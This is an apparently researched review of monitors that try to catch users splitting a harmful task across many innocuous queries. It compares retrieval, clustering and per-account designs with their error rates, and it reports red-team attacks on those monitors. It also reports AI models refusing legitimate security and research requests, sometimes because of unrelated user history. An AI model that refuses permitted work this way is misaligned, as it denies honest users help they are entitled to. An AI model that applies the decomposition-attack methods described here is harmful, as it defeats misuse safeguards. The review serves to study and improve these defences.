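In Liao and colleagues' design, the company keeps a bank of past requests. When a new request arrives, a small encoder trained to compare requests by purpose finds the few closest matches in the bank. A language model then reads the new request together with these matches, describes in one sentence the task they most likely come from, and labels that task harmful or harmless. The model is instructed to answer "harmless" if the requests are clearly unrelated.

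The researchers tested the search on 334 tasks that the encoder had not seen in training. Half were harmful, and each had about six requests on average. For every request, the encoder had to find its siblings, the other requests from the same task. This table shows the average share of siblings among the top ten results:

| Encoder | Parameters | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, before training on purpose | 22 million | 69% | 53% |
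| Qwen3-Embedding | 600 million | 72% | 59% |
| MiniLM, after training on purpose | 22 million | 77% | 65% |

Training an encoder to recognize purpose helped more than using a model over 25 times larger. However, the untrained encoder found 69 percent of the siblings, so many of them must have been fairly similar in topic. Rewording the requests lowered each encoder's score by 12 to 16 percentage points, which suggests that even the trained one relied partly on shared vocabulary, and the ticket questions have very little vocabulary in common.

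Liao and colleagues then mixed the siblings into 50,000 real queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The trained encoder's top result was a sibling 95.7 percent of the time, but even the untrained encoder scored 88 percent. This test was easier than it sounds because the bank contained no requests from any other test task, so the siblings may have stood out by their style alone.

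When the researchers added five close look-alikes from other tasks for each request, the trained encoder's score fell to 77 percent, and the other encoders scored between 69 and 73 percent. The researchers had used the trained encoder to choose the look-alikes, which made the test especially hard for it. They conclude that look-alikes are a bigger problem than the number of requests.

Requests from harmful tasks were much harder to match, possibly because many of those tasks resemble each other. In the hardest version of the test, the five encoders found a sibling first for 51 to 62 percent of them, compared with 88 to 96 percent of requests from harmless tasks. A monitor that confuses two harmful tasks may still reach the right verdict, but it would be using one person's requests as evidence against another.

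The next table shows how well four small language models judged the retrieved requests. Recall here is the share of individual requests from harmful tasks that a model labelled harmful.

| Judge | Recall, 1 retrieved request | Recall, 5 retrieved requests | False-positive rate, 5 retrieved requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 72.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 58.5% | 3.5% |
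| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 76.5% | 9.0% |

More context helped every judge. But when Liao and colleagues skipped the search and gave Llama five true siblings, its recall rose only to 77.5 percent, so most of the remaining misses came from the judge rather than the search. A stronger language model would probably do better. True siblings raised Llama's precision from 91 to 95 percent, which suggests that better searching would mainly reduce the number of innocent users flagged. The researchers present the method as a way to choose cases for review rather than a finished defence.

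### Matching requests without knowing who sent them

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has the text of each request but no information about who sent it. Requests from all users arrive in one mixed stream, and the system has to find the parts of a harmful task among them.

TwinGate uses two encoders, an ordinary one and a specially trained one. The second encoder's training pulls together the parts of each harmful task and pushes harmless requests away from them. It never pulls harmless requests towards each other, because they would then also form tight groups, and closeness would no longer be a sign of harm.

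Each new request goes through these steps:

1. The ordinary encoder looks for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, the new request gets the same decision.
2. Otherwise, the second encoder finds the closest earlier request. If the two are close enough, TwinGate blocks the new one.
3. If nothing is close enough, the assistant answers.

TwinGate then stores both embeddings and the decision. It uses closeness under the second encoder as evidence and never has a language model work out the plan. The first part of a new harmful task will usually get through because there is nothing for it to match.

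Under the first step, once a common question such as how to print sharp images at home has been answered, anyone who asks it again automatically gets an answer. That includes the guide-writer, whom the rule is meant to help, but also the forger. Wrong decisions carry over too, so one mistaken block could lead to blocks for everyone who later asks nearly the same question.

The researchers built a dataset of 3.62 million requests. It contains about 604,000 separate harmless queries, 250,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful tasks. The same language models split both kinds of task into parts, so that writing style wouldn't reveal which tasks were harmful. In a test on a tenth of the tasks, which were kept out of training, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76 percent of the harmful tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2 percent of the harmless requests.

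A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false-positive rate above 10 percent, nearly 100 times TwinGate's rate at the same recall. This is a weak comparison because most of the recent requests in a mixed stream come from other users.

TwinGate blocks after a single match, but Sun and colleagues also tried requiring more. Raising the threshold from one match to three lowered recall from 77 to 51 percent and delayed the first block, on average, from about the third request (2.65) to about the fourth (4.11). Waiting for more matches is risky because a whole plan may have only five or six parts.

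The system also needs a lot of memory. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about six million requests, so it would fill up in 100 minutes at 1,000 requests a second, the rate in one of the researchers' tests. Storing a week of that traffic would take about 100 such processors. Sun and colleagues reduce this by merging similar entries, and the system remained nearly as accurate when it stored a quarter as many entries as there were requests. Accuracy began to fall noticeably at 15 percent and collapsed at 10 percent. At a quarter, a week of traffic would take about 25 processors, which a large company could afford, but the company would still have to decide how many weeks of requests to keep, and the system would lose the earliest requests of any plan that took longer.

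Sun and colleagues also ran an automated attacker against TwinGate. The attacker succeeded about 99 percent of the time with no defence and 9 percent with TwinGate. Even when it had a complete copy of the system, its success rate rose only to 18 percent. TwinGate kept the failed attempts in memory, which made later attempts at the same goal easier to match.

### Clustering weak signs of suspicion

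TwinGate uses only similarity as evidence. The monitor that Brown and colleagues proposed in May 2026 uses both similarity and suspicion scores. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based on the conversation it belongs to. An encoder then embeds that conversation, and the system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. The conversation joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and drops duplicates.

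A second language model reviews a request if it is suspicious by itself or if its cluster has collected several moderately suspicious entries from other sessions. The model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it. Four moderately suspicious requests from four accounts can therefore trigger a review even if none would have done so alone.

Comparing each request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and the second model processes only a small share of the traffic. The added delay was negligible for about 99 percent of requests.

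The researchers hid 50 distributed hacking tasks in harmless conversations, mostly with coding agents, and compared the system with the standard monitor, which has no memory of other sessions. As before, they calculated recall over whole campaigns and the false-positive rate over conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Recall with memory | False-positive rate | Recall without memory | False-positive rate |
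|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | 85% | 4.3% | 85% | 9.0% |

With the more sensitive settings, the system with memory reached the same recall with fewer than half as many false positives. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The recall figures in the table don't clearly show this, partly because the false-positive rates differ. They do show that more traffic makes detection harder, since the system needed a false-positive rate of 4.3 percent to match the recall it had reached at about 3 percent with less traffic. A real service could easily have thousands of harmless conversations for every harmful one.

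The harmful tasks were exercises from hacking competitions, which the test's policy forbade, and the harmless traffic was ordinary programming and web browsing. A company's own security testers would look far more like the attackers than most of this traffic did, so the false-positive rates probably don't apply to them.

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the system for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. The attackers showed that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous entries could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers now assign each request to several related clusters and pass on only the most suspicious entries.

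The exercise also showed that the system could catch ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to do. People who try to break a model's safeguards tend to reuse variations of the same prompt, even from new accounts, so their failed attempts end up in the same clusters. This helps only against people who repeat themselves, since a forger who asks four different questions once each leaves much less to cluster.

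### Keeping a record for each account

If the service can tell which requests come from the same account, it has far fewer to search through. It still has to decide what to keep from what may be hundreds of conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested one way to make that decision, as part of a benchmark for harmful projects that users spread over separate queries.

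The benchmark consists of 50 multiple-choice questions about biology and 15 about cybersecurity. Each had to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, answerable by a strong model, and harmful enough that a strong model with safeguards would normally refuse it. Easier questions wouldn't show whether the strong model had helped, since the weak one could have answered them alone. The researchers call the extra help misuse uplift:

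$$\text{uplift} = \text{success rate with the strong model's help} - \text{success rate of the weak model alone}$$

When asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1 percent of the biology questions correctly, mainly because it refused to answer. A weak model that split the questions into parts and combined GPT-5's answers got 51 percent right.

These parts were hard to recognize individually. Llama Guard 3 separated them from parts of less harmful biology questions with an AUC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. Its AUC for ordinary jailbreaks was 0.71. Training it on examples from the benchmark raised its AUC to 0.76 for the parts and 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks.

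The account-based defence scores every prompt and keeps the 30 most suspicious from each user's history, which held up to 400 prompts in the tests. With each new prompt, a language model reads the saved ones and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. The defence raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the specially trained Llama Guard, probably because that smaller model is worse at reasoning over a list of prompts.

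Saving the most suspicious prompts works better than saving the most recent ones, because ordinary questions are less likely to push an early clue out of the record. A lot of harmless material still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every judge. The defence also depends on each prompt's score, so it could discard all four ticket questions before anyone considered them together.

*Magnet* avoids this problem by recording what the user has obtained rather than how suspicious each request looked. Its expert-written lists of what each attack requires work much like a plan library. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks which of the listed capabilities it provided. The user's record is the union of these marks:

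$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

Here each *v* is a row of ones and zeros for one session, and *V* has a one wherever any session has one. The system flags the user once the record covers a set share of the capabilities required for any one attack. A refused request adds nothing to the record because the assistant provided no help.

If forgery requires four pieces of knowledge and the threshold is three, *Magnet* flags both the forger and the guide-writer after their third ticket answer, even if months have passed since the first. It ignores what users say about their purpose because anyone can invent one, so it can't take the guide-writer's true explanation into account. The record also never shrinks, so someone who uses an assistant for years will gradually collect capabilities from unrelated projects. In contrast, the model that best matched human judgment in Baker and colleagues'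 experiments gave older evidence less weight.

The paper compares three methods on 336 scenarios, some harmful and some harmless:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each session separately | 96% | 45% |
| Judge the 20 messages most similar to known attacks | 95% | 72% |
| *Magnet* | about 95% | 75% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and *Magnet*'s list of capabilities added only three percentage points. The list made more difference when a user's history contained many copies of the same messages. With 25 copies, *Magnet*'s recall fell from 73 to 66 percent, while the 20-message method's fell from 59 to 43 percent because duplicates took up most of its places.

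The scenarios covered only phishing and homemade firebombs, and all the harmful requests came from one account. Some of the scenarios labeled harmless were failed attacks, in which the user had a harmful plan but didn't get enough help to carry it out. That label makes sense for a system that measures capability, but a company looking for people with harmful plans would label them differently.

### Do better models increase the risk?

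Liao and colleagues also ask whether the risk from combined answers grows as models improve. They compare a deployed model with an imaginary reference model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. Suppose a user asks *k* permitted questions and combines the answers. Let *R* be the probability that the result is something forbidden, and *R\** the same probability with the reference model's answers. Their risk-transfer bound is

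$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i}$$

*Δᵢ* is the model's excess loss on question *i*, which measures how far its answers are, on average, from the reference model's. In the proof, the differences for the individual answers add up if the model answers each question separately, and combining the answers can't increase the total. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits how much the probability of any outcome can change for a given total difference.

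If the training data contain all the pieces of a forbidden result, someone may be able to assemble it from the reference model's answers. A deployed model that closely imitates the reference model must then pose nearly the same risk, even if the full instructions never appeared in its training data. Larger models usually have lower excess loss, which makes the bound tighter.

The real risk can move in either direction within the bound, so it doesn't necessarily rise each time an improvement tightens the bound. Nor does the bound create a risk where the training data lack the necessary pieces. It is also loose in practice. Guaranteeing that the two probabilities are within 10 percentage points for five questions requires an excess loss of at most 0.004 per whole answer. A 200-token answer with an excess loss of 0.01 per token has a total excess loss of 2. The bound for five such answers is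 about 2.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Training a model to refuse some questions also moves it away from the reference model, which loosens the bound further.

The experiments are better evidence. Liao and colleagues gave eight models the same harmless-looking questions from 600 harmful projects, then had four language models compare the combined answers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models often gave answers that were more useful for the harmful goal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19 percent of the questions, more than any other model, but its combined answers were still among the most useful. The four judging models often disagreed, and no human experts checked their judgments.

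### What each design assumes

The designs differ mainly in how they decide that two requests belong together:

| Design | Needs a stable account? | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then classify | No | The encoder has learned which requests belong together |
| TwinGate | No | Parts of harmful tasks lie close together and harmless requests don't |
| Online clustering | No | Attackers leave repeated, related and slightly suspicious requests |
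| 30 most suspicious prompts | Yes | At least some requests look suspicious |
| *Magnet* | Yes | Experts have already listed the parts of the attack |

A stable account solves part of the search problem, but a user can open more than one. Brown, Sabbaghi and their colleagues argue that switching accounts still has drawbacks for the user, since each account may need its own payment details or identity check, and the switching itself can look unusual. Shared accounts can also mislead. If a family shares one, a teenager's questions about holograms and a parent's questions about resale sites could look like one person's plan.

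A more basic problem for designs that ignore identity is that the same four requests could come from one person who combines the answers or from four unconnected people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that no analysis of the requests alone can distinguish these cases if everything visible to the service is the same in both. In its tests, which included an adapted version of TwinGate, no defence both stopped the attacks and kept false blocks within the set limits. TwinGate did much better in its own tests, but the later paper's tests included many harmless users who needed exactly the same help as the attackers. The later paper concludes that a service needs something beyond the text, such as reliable links between identities or a barrier to creating new ones.

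*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied a different kind of misuse, in which someone uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy of it. Using real chat logs, Khilar tried to detect such campaigns from the queries alone. This was difficult because students with the same homework and companies with automated scripts also send similar queries from many accounts. A campaign is detectable only if it looks more unusual than any of these innocent groups active in the same week.

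Khilar proves a limit on detection. Suppose a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like a campaign in one week out of 20, and the company accepts a false alarm in at most one week out of 100. The monitor can then detect the campaign in at most 20 percent of the weeks when it is active, because a higher detection rate would push false alarms about the ordinary group above the accepted rate.

In the main tests, campaigns that made no effort to blend in were visible in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, but their accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the monitored accounts. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, none of the detectors was both sensitive and reliable. Results improved greatly when the company already knew some of the campaign's accounts from other evidence, such as payment details. Given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, the method found 96 to 100 percent of the full set, though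 this test assumed the company knew the campaign's size and could choose an ideal threshold. Similarity between requests may therefore be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one.

A ticket forger with four accounts would be much harder to find than these campaigns, which used 50 accounts and about 1,640 queries a week. Four questions are too little data for clustering or a statistical test to detect much. TwinGate and the retrieval system need only one or two good matches, but they depend on having learned that these particular questions belong together.

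Researchers made most of the harmful plans in these studies themselves, usually with language models. Even where the harmless requests came from real users, the harmful ones did not. A plan that a language model splits into six neat parts may be easier to reassemble than one that a person pursues over several weeks, with false starts and some of the work done elsewhere. The encoders may also have learned how particular models split up tasks. Sun and colleagues checked for this by testing TwinGate on tasks split by a model they had left out of its training. It did only slightly worse, but that model was closely related to one they had used in training.

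Nobody outside the AI companies can say how common such plans are. Liao and colleagues note that estimating their number would require private logs from real services, which they don't have.

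## False suspicion and the choice of response

When harmful plans are rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 10 conversations in a million belong to a harmful plan, and a detector flags 76 percent of those and 0.2 percent of the rest, roughly the rates Sun and colleagues report for TwinGate. It would flag about 8 of the 10 and about 2,000 others, so only 0.4 percent of its flags would be correct.

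The same detector looks much better where harmful plans are more common:

| Harmful conversations per million | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 76 | 2,000 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 760 | 2,000 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 7,600 | 1,980 | 79% |

About 1 percent of the separate tasks and queries in Sun and colleagues' dataset are harmful, as in the last row, while many benchmarks contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, changes with the share of harmful cases, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead.

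A flag from this detector is strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a harmful plan by 380 (76 percent divided by 0.2 percent). But those odds start at about 1 to 100,000. Even catching all 10 harmful conversations would leave precision at only 0.5 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 8 in a million, roughly 260 times lower than it is.

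### Small errors, repeated

A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 50 turns is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

Similarly, someone who has 500 harmless conversations in a year, each with a 0.2 percent chance of a false flag, has a 63 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

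But errors are rarely independent, because the same person tends to ask about the same things. Suppose the 0.1 percent average comes entirely from 1 percent of users, whose work leads to a false flag on 10 percent of their turns. Over 50 turns, the monitor wrongly flags 99.5 percent of that group, or only about 1 percent of all users. The average rate is the same as it was with independent errors, but nearly all the mistakes now affect people in one line of work.

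Published rates are also hard to compare because they count different things. Sun and colleagues report recall per task and false positives per request, so treating both as rates per conversation is a simplification. Brown and colleagues count campaigns and conversations, while Shen and colleagues count only conversations. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.2 percent per request equals about 2 percent per ten-request conversation, so a monitor with a lower published rate may be no better.

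### Whose honest work looks harmful?

Some of the best-documented refusals of legitimate requests involve security workers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 6.6 percent. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading logs.

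Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" drew refusals 2.7 times as often as other prompts, but these words explained only part of the pattern. A classifier given each prompt's embedding predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for one given only whether the prompt contained such words or a claim of authorization. The models seem to have refused prompts whose overall meaning was close to something harmful. A monitor that links requests by their embeddings could easily make the same mistake.

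The refusal rate depends heavily on the setting and on what counts as a refusal. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for security testing, found only 6 refusals in 648 attempts (0.9 percent) to write or revise attack code. Campbell and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, but they counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, while *PentestEval* counted only clear refusals.

Newer models can be inconsistent about what they refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. Most were harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The best-known collections of this kind have become too easy to reveal many mistakes. But each model refused between 9 and 144 of the harmless and controversial prompts on some tries and answered them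 on others, so whether an honest user gets an answer to one of those prompts depends partly on luck.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent that same month to reduce false positives. The company kept the blocks on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. But chemists who study poisons and doctors who treat poisoning can have good reasons to ask about toxicology.

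Writers can also come under false suspicion. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money asks about overloaded circuits, old wiring and how electrical cords start fires. A novelist writing about arson, a journalist investigating a suspicious fire or a person buying an old house could ask the same three questions.

None of these studies compares refusals by users' dialect, first language or nationality. Differences between these groups are a reasonable worry because Kunievsky and Evans found that models are sensitive to phrasing, which often reflects dialect and education. Even a large difference may not show in an overall error rate. If 10 percent of users write in a dialect that a monitor wrongly flags four times as often as other users' writing, they account for 31 percent of the false flags.

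### Plans that nobody had

A monitor that stores earlier requests can also mistake unrelated questions for parts of a single plan. Liao and colleagues warn that their own system could block innocent users this way.

The risk grows quickly with the length of the record. A record of 20 requests contains 4,845 sets of four, while a record of 400 contains about a billion. If one set in a million happens to look like part of a crime, the shorter record probably contains none and the longer one about a thousand. A retrieval system doesn't check every set, but it searches for the requests that fit together best. The judge then sees four or five requests that seem closely connected and may not know that the system chose them from 400. The guide-writer who once asked about banknotes for a child's school project could look like a more serious forger than the real one.

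An assistant can also misuse what it remembers about a user even when no separate monitor is involved. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports about assistants and chatbots, many involving a user's history. In one, an assistant refused a technical request and mentioned the user's earlier, unrelated remark about sleeping badly. In another, an engineering student asked for help choosing electrical parts for an aerospace project. The assistant refused on safety grounds when the student was logged in, then gave detailed help when the student was signed out. The student's history may have caused the refusal, but a model can also give different answers to the same request by chance. Yang searched for accounts like these, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

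Jordan's experiments provide better evidence that even one harmless question can affect a later answer. Jordan asked nine models for a critical opinion about a type of institution, either directly or after they had answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. All nine complied less often after the neutral question, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell from 29 to 11 percent. These requests were for opinions, so the effect might not occur with requests about holograms or printers.

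### How sure does an assistant have to be?

The answer depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the user has a harmful plan, *B* the cost of stopping a harmless user and *H* the harm that stopping a harmful one would prevent. Acting is worthwhile if the expected harm prevented exceeds the expected cost to an innocent user:

$$pH > (1-p)B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

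If *H* is a thousand times *B*, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. The probability for the flagged users in the opening example is 0.4 percent, which is above the threshold. Acting on every flag would prevent about 8 harms of 1,000*B* each and impose *B* on each of 2,000 innocent people. A response can therefore be justified even though the person who receives it is almost certainly innocent.

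But *B* and *H* are different for each response. The next table uses invented costs, measured in units of the trouble caused by one unnecessary question:

| Response | *B* | *H* | Better than doing nothing if *p* exceeds | Better than the row above if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% | |
| Give a less detailed answer | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| Refuse | 20 | 6,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
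| Suspend the account | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

The last column uses the same formula, but with the extra trouble caused and extra harm prevented instead of the totals. At 0.4 percent, refusing is better than doing nothing, but a less detailed answer is better still. Refusing would prevent slightly more harm than a less detailed answer but cause innocent users four times as much trouble. Suspension would be a very bad choice, because about 260 innocent people would lose their accounts for every harmful user stopped.

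An accusation does harm beyond these drawbacks because it makes a claim about the person. If an assistant tells users who each have a 0.4 percent chance of planning fraud that they seem to be planning it, it will be wrong about 99.6 percent of them. A less detailed answer makes no such claim, and many users will never notice the omission.

In the formula, *H* should include only the harm that the response prevents, which may be very little if a forger can find the same information with a search engine. Blocking before the user has learned enough to do harm will stop more innocent people than blocking later.

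A very large *H* leads to a different problem. If the possible harm is a billion times the harm done by refusing, the threshold is one in a billion. Almost everyone who asks about the subject is above that threshold before the assistant has looked at any evidence, so under the formula, the assistant should restrict everyone. This may be a reasonable policy for a few subjects, such as parts of virology, but it doesn't require the assistant to recognize a plan.

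The formula also adds up harms across people and doesn't account for who bears them. Two thousand small inconveniences are less troubling if they affect 2,000 people than if they mostly affect the same 50 security testers every week.

### Asking what the information is for

An assistant can improve its estimate of *p* by gathering more evidence. Amato and Baisero call this active goal recognition. In their example, a robot has to clean a bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen and open the right door for a person who is about to leave. It can see the person only from certain places, so watching them takes time away from its other jobs. The method assigns penalties to the robot's ordinary work, to looking and to guessing the wrong door, then finds the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

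For an assistant, the equivalent of looking is asking the user a question. Asking is worthwhile only if some answer would change what the assistant does next. For example, an assistant has no reason to ask why someone wants a list of well-known resale sites if it will provide the list whatever the answer.

Amato and Baisero's model assumes that the robot's observations are accurate and that the person behaves the same whether or not it is watching. A user who answers a question, however, can choose what to say. Suppose a user is equally likely to be a forger or a guide-writer, and 90 percent of guide-writers would give a convincing explanation. If only 10 percent of forgers would do so, a convincing explanation lowers the chance of forgery to 10 percent. If 80 percent of forgers would invent one, it lowers the chance only to 47 percent. So the question works well with forgers who lie badly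 or not at all, but is nearly useless with those who lie well.

Explanations do help honest users. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested 14 models on 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student asking how people impersonate celebrities online. The assistant didn't have to ask for an explanation, because a simulated user volunteered one in a later message. The researchers then measured how much of the harmless information the user needed had appeared in the answers, and how many conversations included a harmful answer:

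| | Useful information, first answer | Useful information, after explaining | Harmful, first answer | Harmful, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 75% | 9% | 65% |

The increase in harmful answers ranged from 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the increase comes from the counting method, because a longer conversation contains more answers and a single harmful one is enough for the whole conversation to count as harmful. Still, an explanation can clearly make a model less careful.

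The simulated users never lied, so the test can't measure how well a model detects false explanations. A liar who typed the same words would get the same answers, including the harmful ones.

Explaining their purpose got users more useful answers than the model's average, while complaining about a refusal without adding information got them less useful ones. Real people who feel misunderstood may well complain first.

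Campbell and colleagues found the opposite effect in their older models. The models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that mentioned authorization, for example by stating that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of other prompts. The students may have mentioned it more often when they were asking for something sensitive. But when the researchers rephrased the refused prompts without the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. Some of that drop could have come from trying again. The models may also have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak because people often use them in jailbreaks, in which case honest defenders were refused because other people had lied.

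### Judging the answer instead of the person

An assistant could also consider only what its answer would enable, without judging the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to either answer or refuse a request, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks, o3 fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more like a request for instructions.

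GPT-5 learned to choose among three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details (a safe completion), and a refusal that suggests something else. During training, the reward for each response was

$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* measures how helpful the response is and *s* how safe it is, each from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets very little. Pointing the user to a safe alternative counts as helpful, so it earns more reward than only refusing.

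The researchers compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with an unclear purpose and by 10 on openly malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85 percent of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 percent of comparisons and o3 in 32 percent. The two models differed in many ways besides their safety training, but in a controlled experiment, changing only the safety training also made answers more helpful without making them less safe overall.

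GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 15 percent of its unsafe answers could have led to moderate or severe harm, compared with 43 percent of o3's.

In another of Jordan's experiments, models refused 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. When the requests asked for an explanation of the same topic instead, the models no longer refused in 263 cases. So a model can often give a general answer when it would refuse a detailed one, and the general answer may be all the guide-writer needs.

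The argument for judging answers by what they enable, whatever the user's intent, is that the danger of an answer doesn't depend on the honesty of the person who asked. An assistant that judges this way treats the forger and the guide-writer the same, so the forger gains nothing by lying and the assistant doesn't have to accuse anyone. These are considerable advantages when the assistant often can't tell the two apart.

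But four harmless answers may together be enough to forge a ticket, and even partial refusals can leave users with pieces to combine, as Liao and colleagues point out. A running record like *Magnet*'s could catch this, but it would eventually stop the guide-writer too.

Some honest people also need the details that a safe completion leaves out. A security tester, for example, may need working attack code rather than general precautions to check that a repair has succeeded. Intent still matters when the user states it. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse someone who clearly expresses a wish to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

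### Checking who is asking

Verified access gives professionals more help once the company has checked who they are. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to write code that demonstrates a published security flaw. For an ordinary user, the system blocks the request or offers safer help, such as a tool for finding vulnerable software. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the code. If the defender then asks it to test the code on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is open to a smaller group, complies.

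Verification is better evidence than a typed explanation because it is harder to fake. It also lets the company apply a low threshold to strangers without imposing the same restrictions on every professional.

Companies disagree about how widely to offer access to powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was adding tiers for verified users, while Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has a free verification program for security workers who use some of its other models. It warns that approved users may still run into mistaken refusals and blocks.

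Independent workers benefit less from these programs. Anthropic offers individual applicants only its Defense tier. OpenAI has two main tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and individuals can't apply for Red. As of late November 2026, OpenAI applied its standard safeguards to Blue users of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so a self-employed tester generally couldn't get those models to refuse less. Individuals can also lose their approval if they no longer have a hardware security key that OpenAI accepts. That requirement reduces the danger from stolen accounts, but it adds to the burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

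A novelist or freelance journalist may have no employer or licence for a company to check. Verifying someone's profession also doesn't establish what they are planning. The people who misuse an assistant can include real scientists, as Campbell (2026) reported for Engadget in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

### Refusal, human review and suspension

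A refusal may delay a user only briefly. In its standard cybersecurity warning, OpenAI suggests that people who think the block is a mistake rephrase the request, which can help attackers as well as honest users. Zheng and colleagues found that conversations ended up about equally harmful whether they began with a refusal or a helpful answer.

Whether a refusal helps or hurts an honest user's follow-up request also depends on the model. In Jordan's tests with opinion questions, Opus 5 granted a request 66 percent of the time if it had just refused a larger version, compared with 29 percent if the user asked directly. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern, granting 43 percent of requests after a refusal and 59 percent when asked directly.

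Human review can prevent some wrong decisions, but it is slow. If each of the 2,000 false flags in the opening example takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours, or four weeks of one person's work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* allows a 10 percent false-positive rate, which would raise the number of false flags to 100,000 and the review time to more than four years. The paper suggests setting a monitor's threshold according to how many cases people can review.

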